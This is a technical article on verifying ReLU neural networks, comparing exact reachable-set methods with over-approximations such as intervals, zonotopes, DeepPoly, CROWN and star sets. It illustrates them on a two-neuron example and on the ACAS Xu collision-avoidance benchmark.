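# Under-approximation and over-approximation in the verification of ReLU neural networks

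## ReLU networks, safety properties and the exact reachable set

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about every output a trained neural network can produce on a given region of inputs. Testing cannot do this because the region contains infinitely many points, and a network that gives acceptable outputs at a million of them may still give an unacceptable one at another. A verifier (the program that attempts the proof) therefore computes with whole sets of inputs at once and compares the resulting set of outputs with the outputs the designer allows.

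Most verifiers do not compute that set of outputs exactly. Over-approximation produces an *outer set*, which contains every possible output and perhaps some the network cannot produce, so an outer set with no bad outputs proves that the network has none. Under-approximation produces an *inner set*, which contains only outputs that occur, so one bad output in it proves that the network can produce bad outputs. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a computer can find the exact set using only linear inequalities, and both approximations are easiest to understand as ways to reduce that computation.

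### The network and a small example

A ReLU is the function $\max(0,t)$. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates this function with affine maps, meaning multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a constant vector. In the notation of Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, a network $N$ with $L$ layers computes

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(l)}),$$

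starting from the input $h^{(0)} = x$. The matrices $W^{(l)}$ hold the weights and the vectors $b^{(l)}$ the biases, both fixed by training. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and each coordinate with its ReLU is one neuron. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output is $N(x) = z^{(L)}$.

A neuron is *on* when its input is positive and *off* otherwise. When the state of every neuron is fixed, each ReLU either keeps a coordinate or zeroes it, so the whole network is an affine function. A *linear region* is a set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. A neuron is *unstable* over a region of inputs if its own input can take both signs there. Unstable neurons are the only reason verifying a network is harder than verifying a single matrix multiplication.

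A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output is enough to see most of this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1,1]$ and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The four corners of the input square go to $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(-2,0)$, so the pair $(z_1,z_2)$ fills a diamond. ReLU leaves the upper right quarter of the diamond unchanged. It flattens the lower right quarter onto the horizontal axis and the upper left quarter onto the vertical axis, and it sends the lower left quarter to the origin. The result is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The output $y$ is the sum of the two coordinates, so it takes exactly the values in $[0,2]$.

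### Properties and verdicts

A *property* is a pair of sets, an input region $X$ and an allowed output region $Y$. The *reachable set* $R(X) = \{N(x) : x \in X\}$ is the set of all outputs that the network $N$ produces on $X$. The property holds if $R(X)$ lies inside $Y$. Otherwise there is at least one *counterexample*, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. For robustness of an image classifier, $X$ is a small neighbourhood of one image, and $Y$ is the set of score vectors in which the correct label has the highest score.

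We will use two properties of the small network, both with the full square as $X$. Property A requires $y \le 2.5$ and holds with a margin. Property B requires $y \le 1.5$ and fails, for instance at the input $(1,0)$, where $y = 2$.

A verifier can return three verdicts, which the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls "holds", "violated" and "unknown". The two definite verdicts, "holds" and "violated", need separate definitions of correctness because many methods are good at one and useless for the other.

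- A method is **sound for "holds"** if the property really holds whenever the method returns "holds". It is **sound for "violated"** if a counterexample really exists whenever the method returns "violated".
- A method is **complete for "holds"** if, given enough time, it returns "holds" on every property that holds. It is **complete for "violated"** if, given enough time, it returns "violated" on every property that has a counterexample.

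Without a qualifier, "sound" and "complete" cover both verdicts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, though useless. Running the network on random inputs is sound for "violated", because any bad output it finds is real, but it can never justify "holds".

The survey by Liu and colleagues defines soundness as the correctness of "holds" verdicts only, and treats the correctness of "violated" verdicts as part of completeness. Under those definitions, a solver can wrongly return "violated" just because an outer set is not contained in $Y$ and still count as sound. If soundness covers both verdicts, that solver is unsound and should have returned "unknown".

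A program may also lack the guarantees proved for the method it implements. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their procedure is sound and complete, but their implementation uses floating-point arithmetic. They measured the accumulated rounding error and repaired it when it grew too large, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness.

Papers use SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) with opposite meanings. Liang and colleagues apply the terms to the property itself, so SAT means that the property holds and UNSAT that it is violated. The annual tool competition uses the reverse convention because its specification files describe counterexamples, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A satisfiable specification therefore means a violated property, and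 an unsatisfiable one means a proof. Katz and colleagues follow the competition's convention. Liang and colleagues also use the abbreviation "UNS" for "unsafe" in their results, whereas UNSAT in the earlier paper by Katz and colleagues means that the property holds.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Researchers usually compare exact methods on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a system that warns of mid-air collisions. According to Katz and colleagues, the designers had a lookup table that turned sensor measurements into advice. It took more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they replaced it with an array of 45 small neural networks that takes less than 3 MB.

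Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading angle, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There are 45 networks, labelled $N_{1,1}$ to $N_{5,9}$, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the *lowest* score is the best. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 300 ReLUs in all.

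Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and later work has kept them. Property 2 concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away, flying at no more than 60 feet per second while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. "Clear of conflict" must then never have the highest score, which would make it the worst advice available. Property 3 concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead and closing, where "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

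In both cases the bad outputs form a simple shape. A network breaks property 3 exactly when the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the four other scores, a condition given by four linear inequalities. The allowed region $Y$ is everything else and is not convex, but a verifier doesn't need to describe it, because it only has to check whether the reachable set intersects the bad region.

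Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove property 3 on all 42 networks they tested. They did not test $N_{1,7}$, $N_{1,8}$ and $N_{1,9}$, and Liang and colleagues list the property as violated on those three. Property 2 held on one network and failed on 35. Katz and colleagues judged those 35 violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A violation is therefore relative to the specified pair $(X,Y)$, which may itself be wrong.

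### Computing the reachable set exactly

Suppose that $X$ is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. The two standard ways to store a polytope are as a list of inequalities $Ax \le c$, which describe its sides, and as a list of vertices, which are its corners. The polytope consists of everything that lies between its vertices. Both lists define the same region, but their lengths can differ greatly. A box in five dimensions has 10 sides and 32 corners, while a box in 50 dimensions has 100 sides and about $10^{15}$ corners.

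Three operations carry the polytope through one layer.

1. *The affine map.* Apply $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ to the polytope. With vertices this is trivial, since one maps each corner. With inequalities it is awkward whenever the matrix has no inverse, as happens when a layer changes the number of dimensions.
2. *The cut.* For each neuron, check whether the polytope has points on both sides of the plane $z_j = 0$. If it does, the neuron is unstable, and the plane cuts the polytope in two. With inequalities each half costs one extra line. With vertices one has to find the new corners where the plane crosses the edges.
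3. *The projection.* Leave the half with $z_j \ge 0$ alone, and set coordinate $j$ to zero throughout the other half. This is an affine map again, so vertices suit it best.

After the last layer, the reachable set is the union of all the pieces. Every step is exact, so the property holds if and only if no piece intersects the bad region. The method is therefore sound and complete.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, gave an early version of this for unions of polytopes stored as inequalities. They treat all $n$ neurons in a layer at once, with one piece for each of the $2^n$ on/off patterns. Their derivation correctly sets the coordinates of the off neurons to zero, but the formula printed for pieces with some neurons on and some off omits this step. In the small example, the quarter of the diamond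 with $z_1$ on and $z_2$ off should flatten to the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$. Taken literally, the printed formula leaves it as a triangle reaching down to $(0,-2)$, so $y$ would seem to take negative values. Applying the projection from the derivation corrects the formula.

Cutting a polytope is easier when it is described by inequalities, while affine maps and projections are easier with vertices. A program that switches between the two descriptions has to convert between them each time, and no efficient general method for this exists. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, avoid the conversion by storing the vertices together with a record of which vertices, edges and higher-dimensional faces contain which others. A plane cuts the polytope if there are vertices on both sides of it. The new vertices then lie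 on the edges that join the two sides, and the stored record shows how the new faces fit together. An affine map moves the vertices but leaves the record unchanged.

They also make every cut in the input space. They store each piece with the part $P$ of the input region that it came from and the affine function $Mx + d$ that the network has applied to $P$ so far. The plane $a^\top z + c = 0$ in a later layer corresponds to the plane $(a^\top M)x + (a^\top d + c) = 0$ in the input space. For ACAS Xu this means cutting in five dimensions instead of 50. Every output piece also comes with the exact set of inputs that produce it.

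Star sets reach much the same end with less geometry. A star, in the definition that Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, use, consists of a centre $c$, some direction vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and a list of inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ on the coefficients. It stands for the set

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \; : \; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

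An affine map changes the centre $c$ to $Wc + b$ and each direction $v_j$ to $Wv_j$, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. A cut by the half-space $h^\top z \le g$ adds one inequality, $(h^\top V)\alpha \le g - h^\top c$, where $V$ is the matrix of directions, and changes nothing else. Both operations take little computation, which *NNV* (2020), the paper on a verification tool built around stars, identifies as the advantage over ordinary polytopes.

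The small network shows the whole run. Start with centre $(0,0)$, directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, which is the input square. The first affine map turns the directions into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so that $z_1 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and $z_2 = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. The smallest and largest values of $z_1$ are $-2$ and $2$, so the neuron is unstable and the star splits. One copy receives the inequality $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$ and keeps its directions. The other receives $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, and the first entry of both its directions becomes zero. In each copy $z_2$ still ranges from $-2$ to $2$, so both split again. The output layer adds the two coordinates, and four stars come out:

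| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Inequality on the coefficients | Output | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $\alpha_1 \ge \lvert\alpha_2\rvert$ | $2\alpha_1$ | $[0,2]$ |
| on | off | $\alpha_2 \ge \lvert\alpha_1\rvert$ | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ | $[0,2]$ |
| off | on | $-\alpha_2 \ge \lvert\alpha_1\rvert$ | $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ | $[0,2]$ |
| off | off | $-\alpha_1 \ge \lvert\alpha_2\rvert$ | $0$ | $\{0\}$ |

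The coefficients are still the network's inputs, so the third column also lists the linear regions, which are the four triangles formed by the diagonals of the input square. We can check property B by maximising $y$ over each star. The maximum over the first star is 2, at $\alpha_1 = 1$, which gives the counterexample $(1,0)$. All four maxima are below 2.5, as property A requires.

A star does not directly give the range of a neuron's input. Finding that range requires solving two linear programs, one to minimise and one to maximise a linear function under linear inequalities. In principle, this must be done for every neuron in every star. Each program is fast to solve, but Yang and colleagues identify the number of them as the weakness of stars, and the NNV tool takes steps to limit that number.

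All these methods finish one layer before starting the next, so they may not produce a complete output piece until late in the computation. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) instead enumerates the linear regions in the input space one at a time and computes the final output piece for each. It can stop at the first region with an unsafe output, but it must cover every region to prove that the property holds.

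### How many pieces there are

Each unstable neuron can cut every piece in two, so a network with $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, this bound is $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The actual number is usually much smaller, which is why exact methods could be run on ACAS Xu.

In practice most on/off patterns never occur, and for networks with few inputs the reason is geometric. With five inputs and 50 neurons in the first layer, the 50 planes where those neurons switch on or off divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 parts. The neurons have about $10^{15}$ on/off patterns, so nearly all of them match no input. Deeper layers divide these parts further, by an amount that depends on the weights.

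Xiang and colleagues measured how the number of pieces grows in a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. The worst case is $2^{49}$ pieces, more than $5 \times 10^{14}$. Their program found 20 pieces after the first layer and 1,250 at the end, and took 1,238 seconds, or 705 on four processor cores. They also ran 8,000 sample inputs through the network and found that every output fell inside the computed set. This check can reveal a missing piece but not a superfluous one. Twenty minutes is a long time for 49 neurons and only 1,250 pieces, which suggests that the bookkeeping is slow.

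Antal and colleagues give counts for ACAS Xu from their own program, running on eight threads. They used property 4, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and moving away at a lower speed. They also ran a variant with no upper limit on the speed of one's own aircraft, which makes the input region unbounded in one direction.

| Network | Stars, speed limited | Seconds | Stars, speed unlimited | Seconds |
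|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{1,2}$ | 13,143 | 161 | 55,061 | 821 |
| $N_{1,3}$ | 9,837 | 131 | 95,003 | 1,281 |
| $N_{3,2}$ | 8,708 | 85 | 17,637 | 193 |
| $N_{2,1}$ | 5,066 | 48 | 52,478 | 633 |
| $N_{2,4}$ | 913 | 12 | 16,687 | 179 |
| $N_{3,8}$ | 542 | 8 | 1,795 | 39 |

The networks have the same architecture and the question is the same for each, yet $N_{1,2}$ produces 24 times as many stars as $N_{3,8}$. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the computation required. Enlarging the input region multiplies the number of stars by two for $N_{3,2}$ and by eighteen for $N_{2,4}$.

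The same effect accounts for the difference in running time between properties. Properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to a narrow cone ahead, and the exact analysis took 279 and 98 seconds on average, respectively. Properties 1 and 2 leave both angles free, so their input regions are far larger. Property 1 averaged 35,245 seconds, nearly ten hours per network. Property 2 averaged 44,716 seconds, and three of its networks reached the 48-hour limit.

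Reported times also depend a good deal on implementation. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact analysis with stars was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, and over 70 times faster than the same group's analysis with ordinary polytopes. A later tool with better engineering, nnenum, verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

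Two reported running times for star-based analysis alone differ by even more. Liang and colleagues list 40,061 seconds for NNV's exact star analysis on property 4, summed over the networks $N_{1,7}$, $N_{1,8}$ and $N_{1,9}$. Antal and colleagues finished $N_{1,7}$ on that property in 5 seconds, with 642 stars. The network and the input region fix the number of linear regions, so if both groups posed the same problem, most of the gap must come from software, hardware or the way they measured time. A running time for "the exact method" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which program produced it.

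Better engineering lets the exact method handle larger networks but does not stop the number of pieces from doubling. An outer set avoids this doubling by keeping one piece where the exact method keeps two, but it also includes outputs that the network never produces.

### Why no shortcut is in sight

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the input region and the bad output region. This is a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could decide every property without going through the pieces. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

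The argument turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or", a literal being a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network then needs three small components:

- for "not", compute $1 - x$
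- for a clause with literals $a$, $b$ and $c$, compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$, which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0
- for "and", add up the values of the $m$ clauses, which gives $m$ exactly when every clause is true

Take the formula $(p \lor q \lor r) \land (\lnot p \lor q \lor \lnot r) \land (\lnot q \lor r \lor s)$. The assignment $p = 0$, $q = 1$, $r = 1$, $s = 0$ makes the network output 3, so it satisfies the formula. With all four variables at 0, the first clause fails and the output is 2. If we call the output 3 "bad", the counterexamples to the property are exactly the satisfying assignments.

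The construction still has a gap, because the network's inputs are real numbers and can take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, then each literal is ½, each clause sums to 1.5, each clause component outputs 1, and the network outputs $m$ for every formula, satisfiable or not. Katz and colleagues recognized that an extra component was needed to force each input close to 0 or 1. They chose $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon$ and required its value to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$.

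This component does not do its job, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed. At $x = 2\varepsilon$ its value is 0, which the requirement permits, and in fact every input between 0 and 1 passes, including the troublesome ½. Their replacement is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which equals $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$ and is zero only at 0 and at 1. If the bad region also requires this value to be zero for every variable, the translation is correct. The theorem of 2017 was right and its proof was not.

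Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the short proof, without showing that its coordinates can be short numbers. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Given a pattern, the network is affine, and one linear program decides whether some input with that pattern leads to a bad output. It follows that if a counterexample exists, there is one with short coordinates, and that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, however many other nodes they have. The difficulty is in choosing the pattern, which is also what the exact methods spend their time on.

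Other simplifications of the network do not help much. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

A counterexample is a short certificate that a property is violated, since anyone can check it by running the network. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is short for every property that holds. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

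NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the star counts for ACAS Xu show how far a real network can be from it. It means that no algorithm decides every verification problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. For a stronger bound, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. That hypothesis is false. An AI system at OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". The hypothesis can therefore no longer be used to argue that some verification problems must take exponential time.

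## Outer sets: bounds that contain every output

An outer-set method never splits a piece, so it carries a single set through the network. The *slack* is the part of that set that the network never reaches.

The proof that an outer set $O$ can establish a property takes two lines:

$$R(X) \subseteq O \quad \text{because } O \text{ is an outer set,}$$
$$O \subseteq Y \;\Rightarrow\; R(X) \subseteq O \subseteq Y, \quad \text{so the property holds.}$$

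A method can ensure that $O$ contains $R(X)$ by working one layer at a time. If a set contains every possible value of $h^{(l-1)}$, and the affine and ReLU steps each return a set that contains the image of the set they start from, then the result contains every possible value of $h^{(l)}$. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) uses this induction for networks that operate on graphs. The same induction works for every method below, so all of them are sound for "holds".

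### Intervals

The cheapest outer set is a box, which needs only a smallest and a largest value for each neuron. If $c$ is the vector of midpoints and $r$ the vector of half-widths, an affine layer turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. ReLU turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

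In the small network from the previous section, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ both range over $[-2,2]$, so each ReLU output lies in $[0,2]$. Adding these intervals gives $[0,4]$ for the sum $y$, whose true range is $[0,2]$. To reach 4, both neurons would have to output 2 at once, but $z_1 = 2$ only at the input $(1,1)$ and $z_2 = 2$ only at $(1,-1)$. The bound is loose because a box limits each neuron separately, without accounting for which values can occur together. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, call this the dependency problem.

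### The triangle around one ReLU

Tighter methods also keep track of how a neuron's output $h$ depends on its input $z$. Suppose that $z$ lies in $[l,u]$ with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. On this range the graph of ReLU is a flat segment from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$ followed by a rising segment from $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. Joining the two far ends with a straight line gives a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

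$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For a single neuron, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Any convex set that contains the graph must contain the points $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, and therefore the whole triangle with those corners.

For $z$ in $[-2,2]$ the upper line is $\tfrac12 z + 1$. It touches the ReLU at both ends and is furthest above it at $z = 0$, by 1. In general the largest gap between the line and the ReLU is $-ul/(u-l)$. The triangle has area $-ul/2$, which is 2 on $[-2,2]$, and the rectangle that intervals use has area $u(u-l)$, which is 8.

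The triangle has two lower sides, but some methods can use only one lower bound. They may choose any bound $h \ge \alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because $\alpha z$ is at most 0 when $z$ is negative and at most $z$ when $z$ is positive. The remaining methods differ mainly in how they set $\alpha$.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every neuron as a linear expression in a common list of unknowns $e_1, \dots, e_p$, each between $-1$ and $1$:

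$$z = c + g_1e_1 + \dots + g_pe_p.$$

By the definitions in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a zonotope is a star whose coefficients range over a box. A neuron with center $c$ and generator coefficients $g_i$ has the range $c \pm \sum_i |g_i|$, so computing its bounds doesn't require a linear program. An affine layer transforms $c$ and the $g_i$ without losing precision. Because several neurons can share an unknown, the zonotope also captures how their values vary together.

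At an unstable ReLU the output no longer fits such an expression. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides. Their verifier, DeepZ, uses the one with the smallest area:

$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

The top edge of the parallelogram is the upper line of the triangle, and the bottom edge is the parallel line $\lambda z$. The parallelogram's area is $-ul$, twice that of the triangle. The new unknown $e_{\text{new}}$ represents the position between the two lines.

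In the small network $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both ½, which gives

$$h_1 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12e_4,$$

and so $y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac12e_3 + \tfrac12e_4$, which ranges over $[-1,3]$. The terms in $x_2$ cancel, as they should, and the upper bound falls from 4 to 3. The lower bound gets worse, because the line $\lambda z$ dips below zero where the ReLU does not. So the zonotope does not lie inside the interval box. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ it is an octagon of area 7, while the box has area 4 and the true set has area 2. Since both contain every output, a program can compute both and keep the better bound on each side, here $[0,3]$.

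Each ReLU step takes time proportional to the number of unknowns, and each unstable neuron adds one. DeepZ therefore took longer in Singh and colleagues' tests on larger input regions, where more neurons are unstable. It is still fast enough for networks far too large for exact methods. On an image classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to resist perturbations, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking an average of 133 seconds per image.

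### Linear bounds

DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, describe, and CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, drop the requirement that the two lines be parallel. For each neuron they keep one upper and one lower linear function of the neurons before it, along with the numbers $l$ and $u$. For an affine layer both functions are the exact equation. For an unstable ReLU they are

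$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

To find a neuron's range, these methods work backwards. Suppose we want an upper bound on $w_1h_1 + \dots + w_nh_n$. Replace $h_j$ by its upper line if $w_j$ is positive and by its lower line if $w_j$ is negative, then expand the $z_j$ in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. At that point each input takes whichever end of its interval makes the expression largest. In the small network,

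$$y = h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12z_1 + 1 + \tfrac12z_2 + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

Stopping early and inserting the ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$ would give 4 again. The bound is tighter when numbers are inserted only after all possible terms have cancelled.

Singh and colleagues use only one lower line to avoid exponential growth in the number of bounds. If both lower sides of the triangle were available, each $h_j$ with a positive weight could be replaced in two ways in a lower bound, so a sum with $p$ such terms would have $2^p$ lower bounds.

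DeepPoly and CROWN both set $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. They choose 0 when $u < -l$ and 1 when $u > -l$. In the small network $u = -l$, so the two areas are equal. DeepPoly then chooses 0, which gives $[0,3]$, while CROWN chooses 1, which gives $y \ge z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \ge -2$ and hence $[-2,3]$.

An older method, Fast-Lin, always uses the slope $u/(u-l)$, so its two lines form DeepZ's parallelogram. Singh and colleagues found that the two methods had the same precision, as expected, though DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of CROWN's freer choice of slope by searching, for each image, for the largest perturbation at which the bounds still prove robustness. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169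 with CROWN, or 26%. The time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

In a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, working backwards from one neuron takes on the order of $n^2L$ steps. Doing this for all $nL$ neurons takes on the order of $n^3L^2$ steps, which matches the figure Zhang and colleagues give. Computing intervals takes only about $n^2L$ steps for the whole network. Even with the slower backward method, Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

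The final check should use the same backward pass too. Singh and colleagues add a layer to the small network and ask whether one output, with bounds $[1,5.5]$, always exceeds another, with bounds $[0,2]$. Subtracting the ranges only shows that the difference is at least $-1$, which is too weak to prove this. If the backward pass treats the difference as one more neuron, a term common to both outputs cancels and the lower bound rises to 1, which proves the property.

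All of this assumes exact arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding errors, so they remain sound in floating-point arithmetic. According to Singh and colleagues, Fast-Lin does not.

### Optimised slopes

The rule for choosing $\alpha$ looks at one neuron at a time and ignores the question being asked. Suppose the quantity of interest in the small network is $y - x_1$. (An ordinary layer can pass $x_1$ along through the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)$, which is never off.) Its true minimum is 0. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the two neurons, the lower bound is the minimum of

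$$(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2$$

over the input square. If both slopes must be 0 or 1, every choice gives $-1$. With both at ½ the expression vanishes and the bound is 0, which is exact. For $y$ itself the best slopes are both 0.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient steps, as in training a network. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time. The method, now known as α-CROWN, runs well on graphics processors. More running time can tighten its bounds, whereas *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that the bounds from plain CROWN and DeepPoly do not improve with more time.

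If the ranges $[l,u]$ of all hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the bound that a linear program would find using the full triangles. Xu and colleagues point out that their method can give a tighter bound, because the hidden ranges also depend on slopes and their method tightens these ranges together with the output bound, while the linear program keeps them fixed. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN starts with these optimised bounds and splits the problem only if they are too loose.

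### Approximate star sets

Approximate stars keep all three sides of the triangle. They store the same data as exact stars and pass an affine layer in the same way. The difference is at an unstable ReLU. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, describe the step:

1. Find $l$ and $u$ with two linear programs, as in the exact method.
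2. Add a new coefficient that stands for the neuron's output $h$, with the three inequalities of the triangle.
3. Set the neuron's old coordinate to zero in the centre and in every direction, and add a new direction that puts $h$ in its place.

As *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* explains, each layer then produces a single star.

For the small network, the final star has four coefficients, $x_1$, $x_2$, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its constraints are the four inequalities that define the input square and three more for each neuron. Under these constraints, $h_1 + h_2$ has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3, which it reaches, for instance, at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the star is the interval box with one corner cut off along the line $h_1 + h_2 = 3$, and its area is 3.5.

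This table compares the bounds on $y$ and $y - x_1$. The second column gives the area each method leaves around a single ReLU on $[-2,2]$.

| Method | Area for one ReLU | Range of $y$ | Range of $y - x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8 | $[0,4]$ | $[-1,5]$ |
| Zonotope | 4 | $[-1,3]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| DeepPoly ($\alpha = 0$) | 4 | $[0,3]$ | $[-1,2]$ |
| CROWN ($\alpha = 1$) | 4 | $[-2,3]$ | $[-1,2]$ |
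| Optimised slopes | 4 | $[0,3]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| Approximate star | 2 | $[0,3]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| Truth | 0 | $[0,2]$ | $[0,1]$ |

The zonotope is tighter than DeepPoly on one lower bound and looser on the other, so the middle rows are only roughly in order of tightness. None of the methods proves property A, $y \le 2.5$, although it holds.

As with exact stars, most of the computing time goes to solving linear programs, which here get larger as the star gains coefficients. Zhang and colleagues found that solving linear programs for each neuron was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN, even on small networks. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a compromise in the NNV tool called the relaxed star. A parameter controls how much extra looseness to accept. At zero, the result is the approximate star, and at larger values it is a larger set that contains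 the approximate star.

### Where the slack comes from

The slack in the small network has two causes, and the bounds 4 and 3 separate them neatly.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range $[0,2]$ for each ReLU output. The error appears only in the last layer, where adding the two ranges as though the neurons were independent gives an upper bound of 4 instead of the true maximum of 2.

The triangle methods account for both neurons' dependence on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the remaining error comes from the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. At the input $(1,0)$, both neurons receive 1. Each outputs 1, but the upper line allows 1.5, so the sum can reach 3 where the network gives 2. At $(1,1)$, the upper line is exact for the first neuron, but for the second, whose input is 0, it is too high by 1. The two excesses add up to 1 everywhere along the edge $x_1 = 1$, so no choice of input avoids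 the error.

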